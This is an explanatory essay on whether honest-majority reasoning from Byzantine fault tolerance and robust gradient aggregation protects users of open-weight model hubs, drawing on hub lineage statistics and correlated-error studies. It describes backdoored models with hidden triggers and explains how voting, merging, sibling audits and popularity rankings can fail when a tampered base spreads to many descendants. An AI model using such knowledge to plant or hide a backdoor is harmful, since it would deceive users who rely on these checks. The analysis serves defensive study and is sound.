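# Honest-majority assumptions in open-weight model ecosystems

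## What is an honest majority, and where would a model hub rely on one?

An honest-majority assumption is the premise that an adversary controls fewer than half of the participants in a system. Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers and researchers who train one model across many people's devices rely on this premise or a stricter version of it. Theorems about these systems show that, as long as the bad participants stay below some fraction, a suitable rule for combining everyone's contributions gives a result they cannot spoil. Public sites now host millions of open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and alter. People who use these models often reason in a similar way, and a model seems safe to them if it behaves like most others or if a great many people download it. No theorem appears to cover such a site as a whole, so the soundness of this reasoning depends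 on whether the conditions of the older theorems hold there.

### What a hub contains

A model hub is a public site where anyone can publish and download model files. The largest, Hugging Face, listed 3,192,960 models on its *Models* page in late 2026. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used an earlier snapshot of 1.86 million.

Many of these files are derived from others. A base checkpoint is a set of trained weights from which people make other models, called derivatives. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation distinguishes four kinds. A fine-tune comes from further training on new data, which changes the base's weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that leaves the base unchanged and works only in combination with it. A quantised copy stores the weights at lower numerical precision so the model fits on a smaller machine.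 A merge combines the weights of two or more models, often by some form of averaging.

A family consists of a base checkpoint and all the models descended from it, and a model's lineage is its chain of parents. Laufer and colleagues describe the family of Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, which had 147 models, including the base. Many of the derivatives came from outside developers. Eighteen were made directly from the base, five as fine-tunes and thirteen as quantised copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants, yet the family spanned five generations. A merge has more than one parent, so it can belong to two families.

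Publishers supply most of this ancestry information. They name the base model in the model card (the description file that accompanies a model), and Hugging Face infers the type of relation unless the publisher specifies it. A family tree built from these records will therefore include any errors or omissions in what publishers declared.

A hypothetical hub holds 100 fine-tunes, of which 60 descend from base A, 25 from base B and 15 from base C.

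### Backdoors, and what "honest" means for a model

The most important threat for a hub is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small pattern in an image. A coding model with a backdoor could write sound programs for nearly everyone and leave a security hole only when the prompt mentions a certain company. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which it produces the attacker's intended output. Someone who tests the model without knowing the trigger will usually see nothing wrong, which is much of the appeal of checking a model against other models.

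"Honest" usually describes people, so it needs a definition when the participants are model files. A natural reading is that a model is honest if no adversary influenced its weights. A well-meaning person can then unknowingly publish a dishonest model by fine-tuning a base that someone else tampered with. On the invented hub, an adversary who altered base A before its release could in principle have a backdoor in 60 of the 100 fine-tunes, even if everyone who published them acted in good faith. The number of honest publishers can therefore differ greatly from the number of honest models.

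### The Byzantine generals

The classical results come from distributed computing, where the participants are processors that may fail. In the worst kind of failure, called a Byzantine fault, a processor may behave arbitrarily, including by sending different messages to different processors and coordinating with other faulty ones. Engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one, but *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that three are not enough if the fault is Byzantine.

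The name dates from 1982, when Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold the problem as a story about an army camped around a city. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

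The generals communicate by messenger, and a traitor can put anything he likes in a message.

With a commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. By the second condition, Lieutenant 1 must attack. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, who is loyal and truthfully reports his order to Lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before, so he must again attack. By the same argument with the orders swapped, Lieutenant 2 must obey the commander's order to retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 tells him. The two loyal lieutenants therefore act differently, which violates the first condition. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal reasoning of this kind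 often leads to errors, and refer to the 1980 paper for the rigorous proof.

Without signatures, agreement despite f traitors needs at least 3f + 1 participants, so more than two-thirds must be loyal. This follows from the three-general case. Suppose some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of f generals. One traitor among the three would corrupt at most f parts, which the method tolerates, so the three could agree despite a traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues also give a method that works with exactly 3f + 1 generals. With four generals, each lieutenant tells the others what he heard from the commander and then takes the majority of the three reports he has. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, the other two lieutenants each have two true reports and one false one.

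If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, the problem can be solved for any number of traitors, because a commander who sends two different signed orders exposes himself as soon as the lieutenants compare them.

A plain vote needs fewer participants than agreement reached through messengers. Schneider's 1990 tutorial, *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, considers identical copies of a program running on separate processors. If f of them may fail in a Byzantine way, 2f + 1 copies are enough, because the remaining f + 1 correct outputs form a majority. This requires the copies to start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order, and each failure to affect only one processor. Schneider says that physically and electrically isolating the processors keeps their failures independent.

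For most uses of a hub, a majority vote is a closer analogy than the Byzantine generals problem, though this is an inference and not a published result. A person who downloads several models and compares their answers to the same question on her own machine doesn't have to reach agreement with anyone else. The stricter honesty threshold from the generals problem would matter if several organisations, each with its own test results, had to agree on whether a model is safe by exchanging unsigned reports.

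On the invented hub, 100 models could tolerate 49 bad ones in a simple vote and 33 under agreement without signatures. Tampering that reached all 60 descendants of base A would exceed both limits. Tampering that reached all 25 descendants of base B would exceed neither, and tampering that reached all 40 descendants of B and C would exceed the limit for agreement but not the limit for a vote. These limits apply only if the 100 models meet Schneider's conditions, which is a generous assumption because a single fault in base A would affect 60 of them.

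### Where people on a hub lean on a majority

People picking a model rely on an honest majority through ordinary habits, without deliberately running a Byzantine protocol. Four of those habits matter here. The list is an interpretation of how people use hubs and is not taken from the literature.

Voting over outputs is the closest to the classical setting. A user sends the same prompt to several models and keeps the most common answer, hoping that the other models outvote one with a backdoor. Lamport and colleagues state that majority voting assumes all non-faulty processors produce the same output. They can assume this because their processors do the same computation on the same input, but two honest language models may word their answers differently or reach different conclusions. If the honest answers scatter while the tampered models all give the same one, the tampered answer can win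 with well under half the votes. For example, if 30 of the 100 fine-tunes respond to a trigger with an identical answer and the other 70 split evenly over four others, the tampered answer wins because no honest answer gets more than 18 votes.

People who merge models rely more loosely on honest contributors outnumbering malicious ones. They hope that averaging will dilute a backdoor. If one of ten fine-tunes carries one, an equal average keeps only a tenth of the change that its publisher made to the weights. But an honest majority does not protect a plain average, because one sufficiently extreme contribution can shift it a long way, however many honest ones there are. Robust aggregators combine inputs in ways that limit how far a bounded number of bad ones can move the result, but their guarantees hold only under certain conditions.

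A third habit is comparing a suspect fine-tune with its siblings. An auditor collects other fine-tunes of the same base as a reference population and checks whether the suspect's weights or behaviour stand out. The majority defines what counts as normal, so this works if most of the reference population is clean. If 40 of the 60 descendants of base A carried the same alteration, the 20 clean ones would look like the anomaly. If the alteration was already in the base and survived fine-tuning, all 60 might share it, and comparing them with each other would not reveal it.

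Popularity signals are another case, with users as the implied voters. Hugging Face sorts its model listing by a "trending" score by default and shows download and like counts beside each entry. These signals measure something narrower than trust. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every web request for certain files in a repository counts as a download, so the figure doesn't show how many people downloaded the model, let alone how many examined it. Downloads and likes can also rank models differently. In the late-2026 listing, one of DeepSeek's models had 117,000 downloads and about 3,470 likes, while a quantised copy from a different account had 1.38 million downloads and 415 likes. Two modified versions from two further accounts appeared on the same page. Users who go by downloads would therefore trust a different publisher from users who go by likes, for what is nominally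 the same model.

Most models on the hub have no crowd of users to follow. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), reported from Hugging Face's own summer survey that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Popularity may help in judging the few models at the top, but it is of very little use to someone looking for a specialised fine-tune.

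### What the classical setting has and a hub lacks

Federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data, shows how much structure the usual guarantees assume. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a service provider that publishes a task, reviews bids from clients and selects who may take part. A server sends each participant the current model, the participants train it on their own data and return updates, and the server combines the updates by a rule fixed in advance. Researchers who study attacks on such systems commonly assume that a certain percentage of the participants are malicious. That percentage is well defined because the provider knows how many clients it selected.

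A hub has no membership list of this kind. Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring survey that the site had 13 million users by the end of 2025 and that they were increasingly making derivatives of their own. The site gained about two million new repositories in the first ten months of 2026, according to the news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). The total keeps changing, and an adversary can add to it. Lamport and colleagues assume that the receiver of a message knows who sent it, which they achieve in practice with fixed lines between processors. An account name on a hub identifies only an account, and one person can open several that look separate, known as Sybil identities. There is also no obvious way to choose f. Schneider notes that designers typically set it from statistics on component reliability, and there are no comparable statistics for the people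 who upload models.

Fine-tunes also lack a shared task. Replicated processors all do the same computation, and federated clients all train for the same published purpose, but people make fine-tunes to get something different from the base model. Laufer and colleagues found that parent and child had different declared tasks in 23% of the fine-tuning links they examined. Even a shared label such as "text generation" can cover both a medical assistant and a fiction writer. Disagreement between two fine-tunes is therefore weak evidence that either one is bad, and a rule that tolerates honest differences must also leave some room for dishonest ones.

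Finally, a hub's users have not agreed on an aggregator, a shared method for combining information from models. In the generals' problem, the loyal parties reach a common decision because they all combine the same information in the same way. On a hub, each user decides which models to gather and what to do with them, so the fraction of bad participants depends on that user's selection, not on the whole site. If 30 of base A's descendants were tampered with, they would make up 30% of the invented hub but half of the reference population for anyone auditing a fine-tune of A. Another user who picked the top ten models from a ranking could get only tampered ones.

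## What do the robust aggregation theorems guarantee, and what do they assume?

Most robust aggregation theorems come from work on distributed training, which includes federated learning. A central server coordinates n workers, f of which are Byzantine. In each round, every honest worker sends the server a gradient, a list of numbers describing how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on that worker's data. A Byzantine worker may send any list of numbers. The server combines the n lists into one and uses it to adjust the weights.

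The theorems limit how far the combined gradient can be from the average of the honest workers' gradients, which is what the server would use if it could identify the honest workers. Someone who merges fine-tunes from a hub has a similar problem, though this comparison is an inference. She combines weight differences (each fine-tune's weights minus those of its base checkpoint) instead of gradients, and does so only once.

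### Mean, median and trimmed mean

The usual way to combine gradients is to average them. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that a single Byzantine worker can force the average to any value, and that weighting the workers differently doesn't help unless the Byzantine worker gets a weight of zero. The proof is simple arithmetic. For example, a worker who knows the other six numbers can make the mean of all seven equal 500 by sending 3,500 minus the sum of the other six.

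Suppose five honest workers send the numbers 6, 8, 10, 11 and 15, whose mean is 10, and two Byzantine workers both send 1,000. The mean of all seven is about 293. The median, the middle number in sorted order, is 11. A trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest numbers and averages the rest. With f = 2, it drops 6, 8 and both 1,000s, and the average of 10, 11 and 15 is 12. The median and trimmed mean would be the same if the Byzantine workers had sent a million.

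A gradient has one number for every weight in the model. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, which are calculated separately for each weight.

### Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, treats each worker's list as a point in space and selects one of the points. An obvious way to do this would be to pick the point with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two colluding workers can defeat that rule, because one can send a very distant point that drags the centre of the whole group away, and the other can send a point at the new centre. Krum avoids this by ignoring distant points:

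1. For each point, find the n − f − 2 other points closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours to get the point's score.
3. Select the point with the lowest score.

With the seven numbers above and f = 2, each number has three neighbours. The number 8 has 6, 10 and 11 as neighbours and a score of 4 + 4 + 9 = 17, which is the lowest. The next lowest is 10, with 21. Each 1,000 has the other as a neighbour at distance zero, but its remaining two neighbours must be honest numbers, so its score is nearly two million. Krum therefore returns 8. The guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, which ensures that a bad point's neighbours can't all be bad. It also requires the random noise in the honest gradients to be small relative to the gradients' length.

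Bad workers can do damage without sending extreme values. If both bad workers copy the honest worker who sent 6, the seven numbers are 6, 6, 6, 8, 10, 11 and 15. The median and the trimmed mean are both 8 and Krum returns 6, while the plain mean is 8.9, which is closer to the honest mean of 10. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found the same pattern when they trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 25 workers, five of which copied an honest one. When workers held different kinds of data, accuracy was 37% with Krum and 64% with the coordinate-wise median, compared with 93% with plain averaging. When all workers had similar data, every rule reached at least 90%.

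### Two definitions of robustness

To compare rules like these, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, defined (f, κ)-robustness. A rule F has this property if, for any n inputs and any subset S containing n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

Here x̄_S is the average of the inputs in S. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and that average, and the right side is κ times the variance within S, so a smaller κ gives a tighter bound. The condition has to hold for every possible S because the server can't tell which n − f inputs are honest.

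In the seven-number example, the honest numbers have a variance of 9.2. The proven κ for the trimmed mean with n = 7 and f = 2 is about 6.7, so the squared error is at most about 61 and the error at most about 7.8. The actual error was 2. The bound depends only on how spread out the honest numbers are, so making the bad numbers more extreme does not change it.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) gives a related definition that treats the inputs as random. Suppose the fraction δ of bad inputs is at most δmax, and the expected squared distance between any two honest inputs is at most ρ². The output of a (δmax, c)-robust aggregator must then have an expected squared distance of at most cδρ² from the honest average. With no bad inputs the error must therefore be zero, which rules out the median and Krum in their basic form. For example,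 if an odd number of honest workers each send +1 or −1 at random, the average will usually be near zero, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1.

The constant c can be large. The 2021 paper's own rule, centred clipping, starts from a guess and limits how far each input can pull the result from that guess. Its guarantee holds when up to 10% of inputs are bad, with c = 4,000, so at 10% the permitted squared error is 400 times ρ². Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise these constants, and the rule did much better in their experiments. Such a theorem mainly shows that the damage is finite and how it scales.

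### Why the limit is one half

The limit follows from comparing two cases with the same inputs. Suppose five of ten workers send 0 and the other five send 1. The honest workers could be those who sent 0 or those who sent 1, and any rule that uses only the numbers must return the same output in both cases. Since the honest inputs agree perfectly in each case, the first definition permits no error, so the output would have to be both 0 and 1. No rule can avoid this contradiction without extra information about who is honest. Weaker guarantees, such as a short list of candidate answers, remain possible with an honest minority.

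Allouah and colleagues show what happens below one half with a lopsided version of the argument, in which n − f workers send 0 and f send 1.

- In one world, the workers who sent 1 are Byzantine. The honest inputs are all 0, so the rule must return exactly 0.
- In the other, f of the workers who sent 0 are Byzantine. The honest inputs are n − 2f zeros and f ones, whose average is f/(n − f), but the rule still returns 0.

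The squared error in the second world is f²/(n − f)², and the variance of the honest inputs is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the error by the variance gives f/(n − 2f), and no rule can have a κ smaller than this. For ten workers, the minimum is 2/6, or about 0.33, when two are bad and 4/2 = 2 when four are, so doubling the number of bad workers from two to four makes the unavoidable error six times as large relative to the honest variance. When five are bad, the denominator is zero and no finite κ is possible.

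The proven values for actual rules are higher:

| κ for ten workers | f = 2 | f = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0.33 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.7 | 36 |
| Median | 7.1 | 36 |
| Krum (slightly modified) | 8 | 18 |

The original Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, so it would not qualify with n = 10 and f = 4. The modified version uses n − f neighbours, counting the point itself, and works for any f below n/2.

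Trimmed mean and Krum both need a value for f in advance. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) shows that the error can be arbitrarily large if that value is too low. In the seven-number example, suppose the worker who sent 15 also turns bad and sends 1,000. A trimmed mean that drops only two numbers from each end then averages 10, 11 and 1,000, and returns about 340.

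Guessing too high is safer but weakens the guarantee. If the guess is f̂, the best achievable κ is proportional to f̂/(n − f − f̂). With ten workers, two of them bad, this ratio is 1/3 for a correct guess and 1 for a guess of four. A hub user with no idea how many models are bad could assume that just under half are, but she would then get the weakest guarantee even if every model were clean.

### When honest workers have different data

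Robust rules can lose accuracy even without an attacker when workers hold different data. In another experiment from the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 honest workers, using data in which some digits were much more common than others. When each worker had a different mix of digits, accuracy fell to about 80% with the coordinate-wise median and 90% with Krum, while plain averaging stayed at 99%. The robust rules treated workers without the common digits as outliers. The paper's remedy, bucketing, averages the inputs in small random groups before applying a robust rule. This makes the inputs more alike, but one bad input corrupts its whole group's average, so the fraction of bad inputs can rise.

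Data differences also lower the breakdown point. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe the differences with two numbers, G and B. They assume that, for any setting of the model's weights, the variance of the honest gradients is at most

G² + B² · ‖average honest gradient‖²

G covers disagreement that remains even at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero. B describes how quickly disagreement may grow away from that point. Under this assumption, they prove that no algorithm can give a useful guarantee unless

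f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

The limit is the usual one half if B = 0, one third if B = 1, and one quarter if B² = 2.

The proof again uses two worlds. In both, the reports from one group of f workers favor moving the model to a distant point, those from another group of f favor leaving it where it is, and those from the remaining n − 2f barely favor either. The first group is Byzantine in one world, and the second is Byzantine in the other. The remaining workers are honest in both worlds, but their reports provide almost no evidence about which group to trust, so the choice is effectively between two groups of equal size.

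A simplified calculation shows where the formula comes from. Suppose f honest workers with a strong preference all send the gradient g, and the remaining honest workers, who are nearly indifferent, send gradients close to zero. The average honest gradient is then fg/(n − f), and the variance of the honest gradients is (n − 2f)/f times the square of that average. The assumption permits this situation if (n − 2f)/f is at most B², or equivalently if f/n is at least 1/(2 + B²). With two bad workers, two honest workers with a strong preference and four nearly indifferent honest workers, the ratio (n − 2f)/f is 4/2 = 2. So if B² = 2, two bad workers out of eight are too many, even though the other six are honest.

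To test this, Allouah and colleagues trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Each of ten honest workers had images of only one digit, and between one and nine Byzantine workers sent corrupted gradients. The server replaced every gradient with the average of its nearest neighbours, then applied Krum, the trimmed mean or one of two kinds of median. All four methods consistently failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, which meant four or more alongside the ten honest ones. An honest majority of more than 70% can therefore be too small, but a quarter isn't a general limit, because this was an extreme case with a very simple model and one type of attack.

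Below the breakdown point, some error remains however long training continues. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on this error. If the variance of the honest gradients is at most ζ², the length of the gradient at the final model can be at least on the order of √κ · ζ, where κ is the aggregator's robustness coefficient. With ten workers and the lowest possible κ, this bound is about 2.4 times as high with four bad workers as with two. It disappears if all honest workers have the same data, because ζ is then zero. The bound applies to the worst aggregator with a given κ, so a particular rule may do better.

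Nobody can calculate a hub's breakdown point from these formulas, because G, B and ζ describe gradients during a shared training run and a hub has only finished models. Still, honest fine-tunes made for a different purpose from the suspect model's are a plausible equivalent of the proof's indifferent workers. They add to the honest majority but provide little evidence about the suspect model.

### Collusion and independence

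The theorems already allow for coordination among attackers, which people sometimes raise as an objection to honest-majority arguments. Blanchard and colleagues let Byzantine workers collaborate and know everything about the system, including what the honest workers send. Yin and colleagues also permit collusion, as do Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025) in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, which studies workers that communicate directly without a trusted server. In that setting, the breakdown point is one third even if every worker can reach every other, the same limit as in the Byzantine generals problem.

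The theorems need a bound on the number of bad inputs and some closeness among the honest ones. The (f, κ) definition contains no probabilities, so it can't require independence. But Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum assumes the honest gradients are independent draws from the same distribution, and the 2021 version of the (δmax, c) definition requires independent honest inputs. The bucketing paper's version of that definition omits the requirement, although the proof that bucketing works still uses it. Allouah and colleagues showed in *Fixing by Mixing* that any (f, κ)-robust rule also meets the bucketing paper's version, regardless of how the inputs depend on one another.

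Independence matters when someone argues that the bound on bad inputs will hold. In the invented hub of 100 fine-tunes, 60 come from base A. If each fine-tune independently had a 10% chance of being tampered with, the chance of 50 or more bad ones would be far below one in a billion. If instead the only risk is a 10% chance that someone tampered with base A in a way that survives in all 60 descendants, the expected number of bad models falls from ten to six, but the chance of a dishonest majority rises to 10%. The theorems are true in both cases, but in the second there is a 10% chance that they don't apply.

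Independence also matters for the claim that combining many honest inputs reduces their noise. Yin and colleagues consider m workers with k independently sampled data points each, a fraction α of the workers being bad. For a well-behaved class of problems, the best achievable error is of the order of

(1/√k) · (α + 1/√m)

The α term is the damage from bad workers, and the 1/√m term is the noise left after averaging. With 100 workers and none bad, averaging cuts the noise to a tenth of one worker's. If 10% are bad, the two terms are equal. The gain from averaging depends on honest errors being partly unrelated, so that they cancel. If 100 honest models all have the same error, their average has it too, and an aggregator that stays close to that average will reproduce it. Shared descent may therefore strengthen the formal guarantee by making honest models more alike, while making their average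 less reliable.

Guarantees for training over many rounds also assume that the same workers are bad in every round. In their 2021 paper, Karimireddy and colleagues showed that any rule that looks at each round separately is vulnerable to attackers who send changes small enough to pass as ordinary noise, because these changes add up over many rounds. Keeping a running average of each worker's gradients exposes the attackers, but only if they can't swap identities. The paper suggests registering participants in advance to stop one attacker from posing as several workers.

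Most of this work aims to protect a model's overall accuracy. The bucketing paper and Chen and colleagues set backdoors aside as a separate problem. A backdoor may need only a modest change to the weights, and a robust aggregator permits some deviation from the honest average whenever honest inputs differ. A merged model could therefore meet the theorem's guarantee and still contain a backdoor.

The right-hand column below is an inference from how hubs work.

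| Assumption | Where the theorems need it | Counterpart on a hub? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of n inputs | Throughout | Yes, once a user has chosen which models to combine; not for the whole site |
| A known bound on bad inputs, below one half | Throughout, and a lower bound when honest data differ | No; there is no reliable way to set f |
| Honest inputs close to each other | Throughout; the error grows with their spread | Partly, for fine-tunes of one base made for similar tasks |
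| An honest average worth having | Throughout | Partly; fine-tunes often serve different purposes |
| A trusted party that combines the inputs | For the limit of one half | Yes, the user's own computer |
| The same participants bad in every round | Repeated training | Not needed for a single merge or comparison |
| Independent honest errors | Noise reduction by averaging, and some proofs | Doubtful, since many models share a base |
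| Independent failures | Outside the theorems, to argue that f is small | Doubtful, since one tampered base can affect a whole family |
| No collusion among bad participants | Nowhere | Not needed |

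## How many independent models does a hub contain?

Models on a hub can fail together for two main reasons. Models that descend from the same weights may all inherit a fault in those weights. Models with no common ancestor may still make the same mistakes, for example because their developers used similar training data. The hub's records show roughly which models share an ancestor, and test results show roughly which ones make the same mistakes. Hugging Face as a whole looks fairly diverse in ancestry, but even models from competing companies appear to make very similar mistakes.

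### Family trees

In their snapshot of 1.86 million models, Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 fine-tunes whose publishers had named a parent, about 10% of the total. Adapters, quantised copies and merges add more links, but adapters and quantised copies are much less likely to have descendants. Many family trees consist of one model with many direct children, though some lineages are nearly 40 generations deep. The model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs.

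The same data show how often two fine-tunes are siblings, meaning that they have the same direct parent. The 191,072 fine-tunes form about 18.3 billion pairs, of which 119.8 million are siblings. Two fine-tunes picked at random therefore have the same parent only about 0.66% of the time, or once in 152 tries. Some sibling groups are large, and the average fine-tune has about 1,250 siblings. But no parent can have more than about 10,500 direct fine-tunes, or 5.5% of the total, because a bigger group would contain more sets of three siblings than Laufer and colleagues counted in the whole dataset. (They published the counts. The percentages, the average and the upper limit are calculations from them.)

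These figures probably understate shared descent. They depend on publishers naming the parent, and about a third of all models had no model card. Missing cards were far more common among models with no recorded relatives, so these models may have been trained from scratch or may just be undocumented. Sibling counts also leave out cousins, which share a base but have different direct parents. Different sizes of nominally the same model, such as Alibaba's Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, count as separate families.

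Merging could eventually make model families hard to separate. Laufer and colleagues suggest that it could join nearly all the models into a single network if it becomes more popular.

### The largest sources of derivatives

More recent counts group models by developer instead of by base checkpoint. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer 2026 survey, which found 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's series of open models, and 82,506 of Google's models. The hub had 2.96 million public models at the time, as 华尔街见闻 reported from the same survey, so these derivatives made up about 5.1% and 2.8% of the hub. The third-largest source was Unsloth, a community account that republishes models in quantised form or ready for fine-tuning. Since Unsloth ranks below Google, the top three together account for at most about 11% of the hub.

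Declared records contradict the common belief that most models on the hub share a few ancestors, though undeclared descendants could raise the proportion that do. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported Alibaba's own count of more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure. Alibaba's count may include models on other sites, but even if all 300,000 were on Hugging Face, they would make up about 10% of the models there.

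Qwen's share has been rising slowly. The series gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 38,000 to 45,000, while the hub grew by about 530,000 models. Qwen derivatives therefore made up 7% to 8% of the hub's growth, compared with 5% of all its models. By the end of November, according to 凤凰网, Qwen had more than 170,000 derivatives.

Qwen derivatives also descend from many different models. Alibaba says it has released more than 460 Qwen models, an average of about 330 derivatives each on Hugging Face's count, though the real distribution is surely uneven. Whether Qwen counts as one source or several hundred depends on where tampering happens. Tampering with one published checkpoint would affect only its descendants, while interfering with Alibaba's training data or software could affect many checkpoints at once.

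### Language models that people download

Shares calculated across the whole hub are a poor guide to the choices facing someone who wants a language model, because the hub also holds image generators, speech models, robot controllers and many files that hardly anyone uses. Concentration seems to be much higher among downloaded language models.

Qwen models had about 2.045 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Qwen had 76% of the three developers' combined downloads. It also leads in derivatives in GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, usually in quantised form. 华尔街见闻 put monthly downloads of Qwen models in this format at 39.6 million, nearly twice as many as Google's Gemma series and more than five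 times as many as Meta's Llama. These comparisons leave out other developers, so they don't give Qwen's share of all language-model downloads.

Models from different companies can share an ancestor. 华尔街见闻 reported that most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tunes, quantised copies or other adaptations of Chinese models. A user who chose several of them for variety could end up with descendants of a single Chinese checkpoint.

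Companies and volunteers who repackage models are also common ancestors of the models built on their copies. A person who fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model relies on both Alibaba and Unsloth, since either could have altered the weights. People who run models at home usually rely on a repackager in this way. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) counted 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen published only 54. When two accounts convert the same checkpoint, tampering with the original can affect both conversions, but each account could also alter its own.

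A single file can matter more than a whole model family. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months, about three-quarters of the Qwen total. A fault in that file could affect its users directly, without passing through a derivative.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Family records can't show whether unrelated models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's, called Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, the researchers checked whether they had chosen the same wrong answer. They looked only at errors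 because two good models will agree on most questions by being right.

On Hugging Face's leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Helm, the figures were 60% and 33%. Every pair on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second exceeded the random rate. However, even independent models would tend to exceed it, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

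A common origin explains part of the agreement. In a regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Hugging Face data, agreement is about 40% for two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures. Sharing a developer adds 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture adds 7.6, for a total of about 54%. Most of the agreement above chance is therefore present even between models that share neither. Accuracy also matters, especially on Helm, where agreement is about 13.5 points higher for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a developer adds only 2.2 points there.

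A developer can copy an architecture, the design of a network, without using anyone else's weights, so the regression doesn't isolate the effect of descent. Two Meta models on Helm offer limited evidence of that effect. One is text-only, and the other can read images and was built from a close relative of the first. The two chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were an even closer pair. They were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and their wrong answers differed on only about four of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Test results can suggest, but not prove, relationships that are missing from the records of model families.

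Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of that gap is legitimate, since a poor candidate should do badly with every firm. But the chance that at least one firm's model would rank an applicant differently from the others was much smaller than it would be with 20 independent models.

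### From correlation to an effective number

A short calculation converts correlation into an effective number of models, meaning how many independent models would carry as much information as a given correlated set. Suppose each of n models makes errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The sum of the errors has n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

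σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m independent models, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, the effective number is n. If ρ is 1, it is 1, because every model makes the same errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the most common human label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number was

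9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

Adding more models with the same correlation would hardly increase the effective number, which approaches 1/ρ (about 2.6 here) as n grows. The table gives the effective number for several values of ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 3 models | 9 models | 100 models | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
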